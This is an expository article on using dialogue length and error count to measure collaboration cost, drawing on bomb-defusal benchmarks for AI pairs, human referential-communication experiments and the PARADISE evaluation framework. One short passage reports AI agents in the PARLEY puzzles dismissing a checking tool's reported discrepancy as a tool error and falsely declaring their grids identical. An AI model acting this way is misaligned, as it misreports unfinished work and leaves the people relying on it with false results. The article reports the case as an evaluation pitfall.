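# Dialogue length and error count as measures of collaboration cost in tests of AI teams

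## What dialogue length and error count measure

Researchers who test how well two partners work together often give them a task that neither can finish alone, then record how many mistakes they make and how long they talk. The partners may be two people, two AI systems or one of each. One such task is the cooperative video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, which AI researchers have used as a basis for tests. One player sees a bomb covered in small puzzles, while the other has the instructions for disarming it but cannot see the bomb, and they can share what they know only by talking. The partner who sees and acts on the puzzle is called the solver, and the partner with the instructions is called the expert.

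In one puzzle, the solver must cut the correct wire on a panel of coloured wires. For a panel of four, the game's *Bomb Defusal Manual* lists rules for the expert to try in order. If there is more than one red wire and the bomb's serial number ends in an odd digit, the solver should cut the last red wire. Otherwise, the solver should cut the first wire if the last is yellow and none is red, or if exactly one is blue. Two further rules cover the remaining cases. Suppose the wires run red, blue, red, yellow from the top. The solver should cut the third wire if the serial number ends in 7, but the first if it ends in 8. So the expert cannot give a safe instruction until the solver reads out the last digit of the serial number, which is elsewhere on the casing.

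The success rate is the share of many such attempts in which the pair completes the task. The error count is the number of wrong actions in one attempt, here the number of wrong wires the solver cuts. The error count alone doesn't show whether an attempt succeeded. A solver who cuts the first wire and then the third succeeds with an error count of one, while a solver who never cuts anything fails with an error count of zero. Dialogue length is how much the partners said before the attempt ended. Wrong actions and the effort of communicating together make up the collaboration cost of the joint task. Wrong wires and spoken sentences have no common unit, so adding the two counts requires deciding how many sentences a wrong wire is worth.

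An error count includes only misunderstandings that end in a wrong action. Suppose the solver calls an orange wire red. If a question from the expert reveals the mistake in time, the error count stays at zero and the correction only adds to the dialogue length. If neither partner notices, the mistake can lead to a wrong cut. Noticing and correcting a misunderstanding during the dialogue is called repair, and a misunderstanding that is repaired early adds to the dialogue length instead of the error count.

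### One dialogue, several lengths

In an invented exchange about the panel above, the solver says, "Four wires: red, blue, red, yellow." The expert asks, "What is the last digit of the serial number?" The solver answers, "Seven." The expert says, "Cut the third wire." The solver cuts it, and the panel is safe.

A turn is one partner's contribution before the other responds, so the dialogue is four turns long. An evaluator who counts only what the solver said gets two turns, or three if the silent cut also counts. *COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024), a solver-expert benchmark that reports both measures, counts only the solver's turns. The dialogue is 20 words long, or 28 tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write) if each word and each punctuation mark makes one token. If the expert is a model that writes 300 tokens of private reasoning before asking its question,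 counting those as well gives 328 tokens, although the partners still exchanged only 20 words. Length can also be measured as elapsed time. Two people might need fifteen seconds to speak the dialogue or a minute to type it, plus any time the solver spends silently turning the bomb over to find the serial number.

Word and turn counts measure different kinds of effort. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of people and vision-language models describing pictures to each other, uses words as a proxy for the overall effort of communicating and turns as a proxy for back-and-forth coordination. A partner who sends one very long message scores badly on words but well on turns.

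The choice of unit can even decide which pairs run out of time. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) connected pairs of AI models to the bomb game itself and ran it in two modes. In the real-time mode, the bomb's clock keeps running while a model generates text, so every token uses up game time. In the other mode, the clock stops during generation and then advances three seconds for each of the solver's turns, so a hundred-word message from the solver uses no more game time than a single word.

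### Grounding and least collaborative effort

The psychologists Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, developed an account of how much partners need to say when one gets the other to pick out an object. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, applied it to other purposes and media. On this account, a contribution is complete only when the partner gives some evidence of having understood it, by nodding, saying "okay" or making a fitting next move. Grounding is the exchange by which partners establish that they have understood each other well enough for the task. In the wire dialogue, the expert's question about the serial number is a fitting next move. The solver can tell from this question that the list of colours got through and that the expert needs something more.

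According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. This replaced older theories that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will identify the object. A speaker may therefore offer a rough description and let the partner help improve it, if that takes less work overall than composing a perfect one. Often the speaker has little choice, because time is short, the object is complicated, or the speaker doesn't know which description the partner will recognise.

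Their evidence came from eight pairs of students who sat with a screen between them, each with the same 12 abstract figures on cards. One student, the director, described the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, arranged the cards to match. Each pair did this six times, with the figures reordered each time. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The error rate over the whole experiment was only 2%, so error counts alone would have given an evaluator almost no information. The partners used the long dialogues of the first round to settle on the names that made the later rounds short, so the length of those dialogues was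 not a sign of failure.

Every extra turn adds to the joint effort, as Clark and Brennan point out, but so do misunderstandings. Their list of eleven costs of communicating includes the work of planning an utterance, the damage done by a fault in it and the work of repairing that fault. More serious misunderstandings do more damage, so a speaker may take more trouble beforehand to avoid them. Partners can therefore improve accuracy by talking more. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time.

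How much effort that talk takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan discuss an earlier experiment in which tutors taught students to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, tutors had the student identify a part before saying what to do with it. At a keyboard, where typing and changing speakers take more effort, they put both steps in one turn. A typed dialogue with half the turns of a spoken one may therefore contain as much instruction.

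The wire panel can show the trade-off between talk and errors. A careful expert always asks for the last digit of the serial number, while a hasty one assumes that it is even. The careful pair always has the exchange above, with four turns, 20 words and no errors. The hasty expert hears the colours and replies, "Cut the first wire." If half of all serial numbers end in an even digit, the hasty pair finishes half the time after two turns and ten words. The other half of the time, the solver cuts a wrong wire and reports, "That was wrong." The pair then needs the question, the answer and a new instruction, which brings the total to six turns and 27 words.

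The hasty pair averages four turns, the same as the careful pair, and 18.5 words, slightly fewer than the careful pair. Both pairs succeed every time. The hasty pair does worse only on error count, averaging half an error per attempt against none. In other comparisons, error count alone would be as inadequate as length is here. A pair that confirmed every colour twice would match the careful pair's zero errors, but its dialogue would be much longer.

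Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. Let *c* be the effort of asking and answering, *p* and *q* the chances of a wrong action without and with the answer, and *L* the total loss from a wrong action, including the talk needed to correct it. Asking is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. For the wire panel, *p* is one half, *q* is zero, *c* is ten words, and *L* is 17 words of repair plus the harm of the wrong cut itself, measured in words. Asking is therefore worthwhile if that harm is equivalent to more than three words.

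This is why the amount of talk needed depends on its purpose. Zeng and colleagues contrast air traffic control, where understanding may have to be perfect, with a chat in a checkout line, where polite engagement is enough. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the effect of stakes with 32 people who gave spoken instructions to a robot. For some participants the robot confirmed its understanding before acting, and for others it simply acted. In each case it either understood correctly or made a plausible mistake. Everyone did two tasks, stocking a shop shelf and preparing a simulated injection for a critically ill patient. Participants found that the robot required the least effort when it understood correctly and simply acted. When it misunderstood and simply acted, they had to notice and repair the mistake themselves.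 In the medical task, however, participants valued the extra talk of confirmation. The study measured effort through ratings and interviews, so it supports the link between stakes and willingness to talk but does not show how many extra words or turns people would accept.

The wish to save effort can also make a dialogue deceptively short. Listeners who let the conversation move on signal that they understand, even if they don't. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that listeners feel pressure to accept what they hear, both to avoid extra steps and to avoid looking incompetent, and that they sometimes feign understanding in the hope that later talk will fill the gaps. This complicates the common assumption that fewer turns mean better understanding. For example, in *Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI*, Jacob et al. (2025) count the turns between two AI agents doing simulated household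 tasks, reasoning that agents who understand precisely what to do in fewer turns can then work efficiently. That is true of agents who do understand, but an evaluator has to look at the agents' actions to find out whether they do. Jacob et al. also count the steps the agents took.

### Four combinations of length and errors

Good and bad teamwork can each produce any combination of a short or long dialogue with few or many errors. A dialogue counts as short or long relative to those of other pairs on the same puzzle, measured in the same unit. The table lists only some of the causes of each combination.

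| Dialogue | Errors | A good reading | A bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Few | The partners already share names for what they see | The solver stopped early and left the task undone |
| Short | Many | Wrong tries are cheap, and guessing is quicker than describing | The solver ignored the expert |
| Long | Few | The partners checked each step because a mistake would be serious | The partners kept talking and the solver never acted |
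| Long | Many | The task has many steps, and the pair recovered from each mistake | The partners never found the misunderstanding behind their mistakes |

Some cases where dialogue length and error count mislead are easy to find in transcripts. *PARLEY* (2026), a set of cooperative puzzles for language models, includes a case in which two agents had to make their grids match. A checking tool reported one remaining difference, but the agents attributed it to an error in the tool and declared the grids identical. A pair that stops there has a shorter dialogue than a pair that keeps looking, and it can't make any more wrong moves. In another case, an agent resubmitted an answer after learning it was incorrect, which added an error but no new information.

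The success rate helps to distinguish good pairs from bad ones in the rows with few errors, because a pair that stopped early or never acted has not finished the task. It helps less in the rows with many errors. Consider a solver who never speaks and cuts the wires on a three-wire panel at random until one works. This solver makes at most two wrong cuts, and one on average. If the rules end the attempt only at the third mistake, the solver succeeds every time, with a dialogue length of zero and no collaboration. On a four-wire panel, the same method succeeds three times in four.

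### Mistake limits, turn limits and censoring

Evaluators usually limit how long an attempt can run. In the bomb game, an attempt ends at the third mistake, or "strike", or when the countdown timer reaches zero. An attempt that reaches the mistake limit is called a strikeout, and one that reaches a limit on time or turns is called a timeout. Parekh and colleagues attribute strikeouts to acting on a wrong belief and timeouts to failing to communicate or act efficiently enough. This is a sensible first reading, but the silent guesser on the wire panel can strike out without having any belief about the wires.

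Errors and talk also affect each other before any limit takes effect. According to the *Bomb Defusal Manual*, the timer runs faster after a strike, so a pair that makes a mistake has less time left to talk. In the game's five-stage memory puzzle, one wrong button sends the solver back to the first stage, which can add a good deal of dialogue as the partners repeat stages they had already solved.

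Limits also distort what the evaluator sees by cutting off counts before they reach their full value, which is called censoring. In an invented example, three pairs attempt a puzzle under limits of twelve turns and three mistakes. Pair A solves it in eight turns with one mistake. Pair B fails after three turns because its solver guesses wrongly three times. Pair C makes no mistakes because it is still discussing colours at the twelfth turn and hasn't cut a wire. Although pairs B and C both failed, B has the shortest dialogue and C has the fewest errors.

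Without the limits, pair B would have made at least three mistakes and pair C would have taken at least twelve turns. Each limit also cut the other count short. Pair B struck out long before the partners had said what they needed to say, and pair C timed out before its solver began to cut, so any mistakes it would have made while cutting were not counted.

The average dialogue length depends on how the evaluator counts failures. The three recorded lengths average 7.7 turns. Counting only pair A, the one pair that succeeded, gives 8. If the evaluator enters every failed attempt at the twelve-turn maximum, the average rises to 10.7. The limits on turns and mistakes matter just as much. With a limit of five mistakes, pair B would have gone on longer, might have made more errors and might even have solved the puzzle by luck, although its partners would have understood each other no better.

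## Human pairs: when lost feedback costs time and when it costs errors

Experimenters often let human pairs talk for as long as they like, which gives the partners time to repair misunderstandings. The partners can do this only if they get some feedback on whether they have understood each other. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, removed part of that feedback for some pairs and all of it for others, then compared the pairs' times and errors.

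Their 38 pairs of Stanford students each built ten small Lego models. The models had six to eight large blocks and didn't look like bridges, animals or buildings, so the partners couldn't simply describe them by a familiar name. The director had a finished model that the builder couldn't see, and explained how to copy it from loose blocks. Fourteen directors could see the builder's blocks and hands as they talked. Another 14 talked across a low barrier that hid the blocks. The remaining ten recorded their instructions alone, and a different builder worked from each recording a week later, pausing and rewinding the tape at will.

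| What the director had to go on | Average time per model | Average words per model | Faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and sight of the blocks | 90 seconds | 213 | 5 of 140 |
| Conversation only | 194 seconds | 450 | 7 of 140 |
| Neither | 274 seconds to record, 245 to build | Not reported | 39 of 100 |

Conversing pairs took more than twice as long and used more than twice as many words when the blocks were hidden, but they built only two more faulty models. Every fault in either group was a single misplaced block. An evaluator who looked only at errors would have concluded that the barrier hardly mattered.

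In the transcripts, pairs used the extra words to check placements. One pair with hidden blocks needed seven turns to place a blue block, because the builder asked about its position and then described the result, and the director had to confirm both. Another director, who could see the builder's table, asked for the same short blue block, saw the builder pick it up, said where to put it and went on to the next one, without the builder speaking at all.

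For one of the ten models, Clark and Krych also timed how long pairs spent checking a block that was already in the right place. This took 21% of the time when the blocks were hidden and 5% when they were visible. Since each block took about 2.5 times as long when hidden, these checks account for roughly a third of the extra time. The director had to ask because they couldn't see the blocks, though the checks look like waste to someone who knows the placements were correct.

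The barrier increased the number of turns even more than the number of words. Directors averaged 19.5 words per turn when they could see the blocks and 12.6 when they couldn't, because they stopped more often for a reply. Dividing the words per model by the average turn length gives about 20 turns per model with the blocks in view and more than 50 without.

Seeing the partner's face did not make up for being unable to see the blocks. Hiding the partners' faces behind a second, higher barrier for half of the models made no significant difference to any measure. Builders who could see both the blocks and their partner's face spent 83% of their time looking at their own blocks. *A look is worth a thousand words* (2001) reports a similar contrast for people talking over video. Pairs whose display let each partner know what the other was looking at needed about half as many words and turns as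 pairs who had only eye contact or only sound.

### Instructions without a reply

Recording the instructions reduced accuracy much more than hiding the blocks did. Builders who worked from a tape got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for pairs who could talk while the blocks were hidden. They also got 12.5% of individual blocks wrong, compared with 0.8%.

Recorded instructions also took more time in total. For this comparison, Clark and Krych give an average of 183 seconds per model for conversing pairs with hidden blocks, slightly below the 194 they give elsewhere. Both partners were busy throughout, so each model took 366 seconds of their combined time. A model built from a recording took 519 seconds, counting both the director's time and the builder's. Losing all interaction therefore raised the total time by about 40% and the share of faulty models about eightfold.

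Directors could think for as long as they wanted before speaking, and builders stopped or rewound the tape nearly eight times per model. But replaying an instruction could not supply a detail the director had left out. The builder with the worst tape got all ten models wrong. A second builder given the same tape got nine wrong, so Clark and Krych largely blame the directors for the differences between pairs. That test used only one tape, but it is unlikely that both builders were just careless.

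Conversation helped most when the director explained badly. Pairs who conversed with the blocks hidden made between zero and two faulty models per pair, while pairs who used tapes made between two and ten.

Feedback after each model may also explain part of this gap. The experimenter showed conversing pairs any mistakes they had made, but directors who recorded their instructions learned nothing about how their builders would do, so they couldn't change habits that confused them. However, the conversing pairs made so few mistakes that this feedback probably taught them little.

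An older experiment separates the effect of interaction from the effect of dialogue length more cleanly. Schober and Clark (1989), as summarised by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, compared matchers in a card-matching task with people who tried to arrange the same cards after only overhearing the conversation. The matchers were almost perfect, while the overhearers placed about 80% of the cards correctly in the first round and 90% by the fourth. Dialogue length was identical for both because they heard the same conversation, but only the matcher could stop the director and ask questions.

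Overhearers who started listening in the third round did worst, at 68% to 73%, even though they could stop and restart the recording. By then the partners were using short names they had agreed on earlier, which were obscure to anyone who had missed the first two rounds.

### Guiding a partner along a route

In the Map Task, two people sit opposite each other, each with a map the other can't see. The instruction giver's map has a route marked on it, and the instruction follower has to draw the same route from the giver's directions. The Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) at the universities of Edinburgh and Glasgow recorded 128 of these dialogues with 64 Glasgow students. A small barrier kept half of the students from seeing their partners' faces.

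The two maps share some landmarks and differ in others. The partners know the maps differ but have to find the differences by talking. According to *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025), these mismatches often make an instruction ambiguous or misleading. If the giver says to pass below the mill, and the follower's map has a mill in another place, the follower can obey exactly and still draw the wrong line.

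To score the result, a researcher traces the giver's route onto a transparent sheet with a grid of one-centimetre squares, lays it over the follower's map and counts the squares between the two routes. This deviation score measures area, not the number of errors. A follower who strays three centimetres from the route for a stretch of five centimetres, probably after misunderstanding something about a landmark, scores 15 square centimetres. A follower who draws a 30-centimetre route half a centimetre too far to the left all the way along gets the same score, but may have understood every instruction and drawn the line a little carelessly.

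Reverdy, Akira and Vogel (2020), in *Map Task Deviation Scores*, couldn't exactly reproduce the deviation scores that accompany the HCRC dialogues, and they found four reasonable ways to calculate them. Small differences in deviation between groups of pairs are therefore weak evidence. The score can still separate pairs who would all get full marks on an easier task, because a hand-drawn route hardly ever matches the original perfectly.

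Boyle, Anderson and Newlands (1994), in *The Effects of Visibility on Dialogue and Performance*, compared pairs who could see each other with pairs who couldn't. Those who couldn't see each other interrupted more often and gave more spoken signals of attention, such as "uh-huh". *Visual signals and children's communication*, by Doherty-Sneddon, McAuley and colleagues, reports that these pairs also needed significantly more words and turns but did the task equally well. As with the hidden Lego blocks, adults made up for the lost feedback by talking more.

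Doherty-Sneddon and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of how adults use the extra talk. When partners could only hear each other, speakers asked more often whether the listener had understood, and listeners checked more often that they had understood correctly. A nod can replace some of these spoken checks when the partners are face to face.

Pairs who could see each other used fewer words in the Map Task but not in Clark and Krych's experiment, where builders seldom looked up from their blocks. The tasks differ in too many other ways to tell whether that explains the different results. Whittaker, in *Theories and Methods in Mediated Communication*, cites a review of 28 studies in which letting adults see as well as hear each other had no effect on tasks such as joint problem-solving. Taking away speech had a much larger effect. In a series of 1970s experiments that Whittaker also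 describes, pairs who could speak were two to three times as efficient as pairs who had to write or type.

Dialogues can also get shorter as accuracy improves. *Collaborative learning of new information in older age*, a systematic review, covers an experiment in which older adults did an adapted Map Task several times. They became faster and more accurate while using fewer words and turns, whether they believed their partner was a person or a computer. In another study in the review, younger and older adults did equally well during the task on route accuracy, words, turns and time, but the younger adults remembered the routes better a week later.

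### Children who did better by talking more

Doherty-Sneddon and colleagues' own experiment shows that the shorter of two dialogues isn't necessarily the better one. They tested 60 pairs of children, aged about six or ten. One child described five patterned blocks, one at a time, and the other picked out the matching blocks from a set of 15. In half of the pairs the children could see each other's faces, and in the rest they could only hear each other. Each pair did three versions of the task, with increasingly abstract patterns.

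The children who couldn't see each other chose more of the right blocks than those who were face to face, and they also talked more, averaging 113 words per child in each dialogue compared with 81. Harder patterns also led to longer dialogues, but with more errors. The children got an average of 4.0 blocks out of five right on the easiest version and 2.3 on the hardest. Because longer dialogues went with better results in the first comparison and worse results in the second, an evaluator who pooled all the dialogues could miss both relationships.

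The number of words was also not enough to explain why the children did better without seeing each other. Average dialogue length alone accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the pairs' scores, which was not statistically significant. It added nothing to the prediction once the researchers controlled for whether the children could see each other.

How the children used the words may matter more. In one dialogue without visual contact, the child choosing the block asked whether the triangles were "wee" and whether there was a gap, then picked the right block. In a face-to-face dialogue about the same block, the describer mentioned two red triangles and something blue, and the other child asked no questions and chose the wrong block.

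Doherty-Sneddon and colleagues suggest that watching a face competes with picturing an abstract shape, because both use the same mental resources. The result would then be specific to tasks that involve picturing abstract shapes. In an earlier experiment with the Map Task, whose landmarks were easy for children to name, six-year-olds did better when they could see each other.

### When only the length still varies

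In repeated matching tasks, adults may make almost no errors from the start, while their dialogues keep getting shorter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's transcripts show how directors went from 41 words per figure to eight. In the simplest exchange, the director names a figure and the matcher accepts it straight away. Pairs settled 18% of the figures this way in the first round and 84% in the sixth. Matchers asked for more description of 36% of the figures in the first round and 3% in the last. Directors corrected themselves 85 times in the first round and six times in the last.

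This shortening seems to require the matcher's replies. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a 1964 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer in which speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated references only if their listeners could reply.

Some of the savings came from having fewer cards to choose from as the matcher placed each one, so later figures in a round needed less description. In the first round, the director's word count fell by an average of 4.6 words with each position, or about 50 words between the first figure and the twelfth. Partners sometimes didn't mention the last figure at all, since the matcher could place the one remaining card correctly without understanding anything about it. By the sixth round, the fall was only 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the remaining cards mattered less by then because the partners already had good names for the figures.

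The corpus that Wang and colleagues released in 2025 comes from an experiment that made this shortcut harder. Calion Lockridge and Susan Brennan recorded the conversations at Stony Brook University in 2001 with ten pairs of students, who sat in separate rooms and talked over an audio link. Each pair matched ten pictures of dogs in four rounds and ten pictures of baskets in another four. The matcher always had three extra pictures, so the partners had to discuss all ten targets and couldn't identify the last one by elimination.

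Every pair got every picture right in every round, for a total of 800 correct matches. The error count therefore can't show differences between pairs, between baskets and dogs, or between rounds. The word count, however, fell by about half from the first round to the second, as the partners began to reuse descriptions they had worked out together.

These pairs made no errors, so the drop in words is good evidence that they became more efficient. If they had also made more mistakes, the drop would be ambiguous, since they might have stopped checking. The perfect scores also depended on the pairs being able to talk for as long as they needed. If the experimenters had ended each dialogue at the average length of a second round, a typical first round would have stopped about halfway through, and the pairs would have had to guess or leave matches unfinished.

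## Train-timetable dialogue systems and the PARADISE formula

The human pairs who matched dogs and baskets made no errors, so evaluators could compare them only on length. Early telephone dialogue systems made many errors, and the system that succeeded more often could also have the longer dialogues. Danieli and Gerbino faced this problem in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* (1995), when they compared two versions of an Italian train-timetable service at CSELT, a telecommunications laboratory in Turin.

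Both versions used the same speech recogniser, which got only about half of the words right in the first trial, but they handled its mistakes differently. One version, which later papers call Agent A, asked callers to confirm what it had heard with a yes or no. If it heard "Trento" when the caller said "Torino", it asked whether the caller wanted to leave from Trento. Agent B put what it had heard into its next question and relied on the caller to object. After mishearing "Milano" as "Merano", it asked what time the caller wanted to leave from Merano.

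Twenty members of the public tried both versions in March 1993, and 15 of the laboratory's staff did so in May.

| Callers and system | Successful dialogues | Turns per dialogue | Time per dialogue | Share of turns spent on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Agent A | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 10% |
| Public, Agent B | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 27% |
| Staff, Agent A | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s | 9.5% |
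| Staff, Agent B | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 15% |

Agent A succeeded more often but took nearly twice as many turns, and we can't tell from these figures which mattered more. If callers rang back after every failure, with the same chance of success each time, members of the public would spend between six and a half and seven minutes per success with either system, while staff would spend about five minutes with Agent A and three and a half with Agent B. But this assumes that a failed call wastes only time, when a caller who believes a wrong answer doesn't ring back and may miss the train.

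The difference in length also had causes other than the confirmation questions. Agent A answered questions about fares and other services, which Agent B didn't, and it continued the dialogue when it had trouble understanding the caller. After asking the caller to repeat something three times without success, Agent B told them to contact a human operator, so some of its dialogues were short because they ended before the task was done.

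### Measuring success with kappa

In *PARADISE* ("paradigm for dialogue system evaluation"), Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed using users' satisfaction to decide how much success and length should count. The evaluator measures each dialogue's success and costs, such as length, asks the users how satisfied they were, and then finds the combination of success and costs that best predicts their answers.

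To measure success, the evaluator lists the pieces of information that the caller and the system have to exchange. In a simplified timetable task there are four: the departure city, the arrival city, whether the caller wants to travel in the morning or evening, and the departure time. The evaluator compares the values at the end of each dialogue with the correct ones and calculates a coefficient called kappa:

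*κ* = (*P*(A) − *P*(E)) / (1 − *P*(E))

*P*(A) is the share of values that are correct, and *P*(E) is the share that would be correct by chance. A *κ* of 1 means every value is correct, and 0 means the results are no better than chance. To estimate *P*(E), the evaluator squares each possible value's share of the answer key and adds the squares.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for 100 dialogues with each agent. Agent A gets 318 of its 400 values correct and Agent B gets 236 of its 400, so *P*(A) is 0.795 and 0.59 respectively. *P*(E) is 0.079 for both, so *κ* is 0.777 for Agent A and 0.555 for Agent B.

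The correction for chance matters when some questions are easier to guess than others. In the same invented data, Agent A gets the departure city right 78% of the time and the choice between morning and evening right 85% of the time. Guessing would be right about 26.5% of the time for the city, which has four possible values, and 50% for the time of day. *κ* is 0.70 for each question when calculated separately. Pooling all the questions, as in the overall figures, hides the difference in how easy they are to guess and understates chance agreement. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates *κ*.

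Kappa gives partial credit, unlike a plain success rate, but it doesn't count errors. Walker, Litman and colleagues concede in a later paper, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998), that the measure doesn't distinguish a wrong solution from a failure to provide one. An agent that sends the caller to the wrong train can therefore score the same as one that finds no train.

### Putting success and costs on one scale

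A cost can be anything in the dialogue that the designers want to keep low, such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time or the share of turns spent on repair. Misunderstandings that the partners correct add to the costs, while those they leave uncorrected lower *κ*.

Walker and colleagues count 23 utterances in a sample dialogue with Agent A, ten of them repairs. An utterance can be shorter than a turn, and Agent A's opening turn contains three. In a sample dialogue with Agent B, they count ten utterances and half a repair. The caller makes one correction, but it also supplies the time of day, so only half of it counts as repair.

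These measures have different units, so the evaluator converts each one to a *z*-score, written *N*(*x*). This is the number of standard deviations by which a dialogue's value lies above or below the average for all the dialogues in the comparison. If dialogues average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a dialogue of 23 utterances has a *z*-score of −0.83. The performance formula is then:

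Performance = *α* × *N*(*κ*) − (*w*₁ × *N*(*c*₁) + *w*₂ × *N*(*c*₂) + …)

Here *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the costs, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their weights, and *α* is the weight on success. Linear regression chooses the weights that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the users' satisfaction ratings. The evaluator can then use the formula to estimate satisfaction with new dialogues without asking the users.

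### The worked example

To show how this works, Walker and colleagues invented ratings and costs for 16 users, eight per agent. Users 5 and 11 had the two sample dialogues above.

| | Satisfaction, 1 to 6 | *κ* | Utterances | Repair utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 5, Agent A | 4 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| User 11, Agent B | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Average, Agent A | 2 | 0.83 | 49.5 | 27 |
| Average, Agent B | 3.5 | 0.66 | 27.8 | 10.1 |

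In the first regression, *κ* and repairs predict satisfaction but the total number of utterances doesn't. That doesn't mean the users were indifferent to length. Utterances and repairs have a correlation of 0.91, so once the regression includes repairs, the total adds little. A second regression without the total gives:

Performance = 0.40 × *N*(*κ*) − 0.78 × *N*(repairs)

The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. User 5's *z*-scores are 0.73 for *κ* and −0.69 for repairs, so the performance score is 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69, or 0.83. User 11, who had fewer repairs, scores 1.43. On average, Agent A gains 0.10 for its higher task success and loses 0.54 for its repairs, for a score of −0.44. Agent B scores 0.44. The difference between the agents falls just short of statistical significance, and Walker and colleagues call it only a trend.

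With these weights, raising *κ* from 0 to 1 improves the performance score as much as removing about 18 repair utterances. Agent A would have the higher score only if the weight on success were nearly three times the weight on repairs, but it is about half.

The invented ratings largely determine this result. One user gets every piece of information right with Agent A after 46 utterances but gives the lowest possible rating, as do two users for whom Agent B gets at least half of the information wrong. The average ratings already favour Agent B, so the regression only explains a preference that was present in the ratings.

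Repairs make up about 55% of utterances for the invented Agent A and 36% for the invented Agent B, whereas in the Italian trials the real Agent A used a smaller share of its turns for corrections than the real Agent B did. Part of this reversal may come from the counting, since the ten repairs in Agent A's sample dialogue include questions that only confirm a city it has already got right. The example therefore doesn't show which of the two Italian systems was better.

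### What real callers cared about

In *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent*, Litman, Pan and Walker (1998) applied the formula to real calls. Twelve researchers each did four tasks with TOOT, a telephone agent for American train times. Afterwards they answered eight questions, such as whether TOOT had understood them, and the sum of their answers was the satisfaction score.

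Three measures predicted satisfaction: whether callers believed they had completed the task, how well TOOT recognised their speech, and how often they interrupted it. Together these accounted for 47% of the variation, about half as much as in the invented example. Callers believed they had succeeded in 39 of the 48 dialogues but had actually succeeded in only 27, and their belief, rather than *κ*, predicted satisfaction. An evaluator who used the resulting weights would give credit for wrong answers that callers accepted.

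Callers who interrupted TOOT more often tended to be less satisfied. Callers sometimes interrupted to shorten its prompts, but they often missed the part that would have revealed a recognition error, and so lost a chance to correct it.

The number of turns and the elapsed time both predicted satisfaction in the 11 dialogues with perfect speech recognition, but neither did across all 48 dialogues. Eleven dialogues is a small sample for a regression with four significant predictors, but elapsed time also predicted satisfaction in the 39 dialogues that callers thought successful. Callers may mind a long dialogue mainly when it has no worse problems.

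### Weights that change with the system

Walker and colleagues also tested ELVIS, an agent that read people's email to them over the telephone. They found that elapsed time predicted satisfaction with ELVIS but interruptions didn't, the opposite of the result for TOOT. Perceived success and speech recognition mattered for both. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes further tests in which a model fitted to one telephone agent predicted ratings of another. The predictions were much better for TOOT than for ANNIE, a voice-dialling agent, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users.

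The weights in the PARADISE formula can change even when the task stays the same. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, ran two experiments on a spoken weather service, with 76 and 68 users. In both, a hidden person did the speech understanding so that recognition errors wouldn't mask the effects of other factors. That person also managed the dialogue in the first experiment, but a program managed it in the second.

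In the first experiment, satisfaction fell mainly as the number of no-data replies from the service rose. In the second, it depended on how often the system checked earlier information, on *κ* and on elapsed time. The two formulas had no predictor in common. After Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about a tenth of the data as outliers, the formulas accounted for 58% and 26% of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 44% and 18% when the outliers were included.

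The ratings may be part of the problem. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Hone and Graham's complaint that the survey questions were based on neither theory nor sound empirical work. Adding up the answers makes sense only if the questions all measure the same thing. Hone (2014) still called for a fully validated questionnaire for speech systems 14 years after that complaint.

Walker and colleagues warned in the original paper against applying one system's weights to another. They wanted researchers to repeat the regression over many tasks and see which predictors held across them. This is a reasonable way to find out what users care about, but until it succeeds, each new system needs its own user ratings.

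### Librarians and their callers

The original paper also suggested using PARADISE for conversations between people. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues tried this in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (2011), using telephone calls to a braille and talking-book library in New York. They analysed 76 calls in which a patron asked for at least one book, and counted a request as successful if the librarian identified a specific book. Two annotators listened to each call and judged how satisfied the patron seemed.

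Passonneau and colleagues fitted a model to 50 calls and tested its 15 predictors on the other 26. The share of successful requests was one of the best predictors in the first group but had no detectable effect in the second. Dialogue costs were also unreliable predictors. The researchers concluded that success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. The call with the lowest share of successful requests, 62.5%, had the highest satisfaction score in the collection, 4.7 out of 5.

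They suggest that the way partners pursue a goal can make up for the effort it takes. A patron who wants any book by a certain author may enjoy choosing one with the librarian, and people who talk over each other while chatting may be getting on well. In the 26 test calls, however, vague requests and overlapping talk outside the book requests were both associated with lower satisfaction after the model controlled for the other predictors. With so many related predictors and so few calls, the data give little support to either the suggestion or its opposite. Even 15 irrelevant predictors would be expected to account for about 60% of the variation among 26 calls, so the model's 79% is less impressive than it looks.

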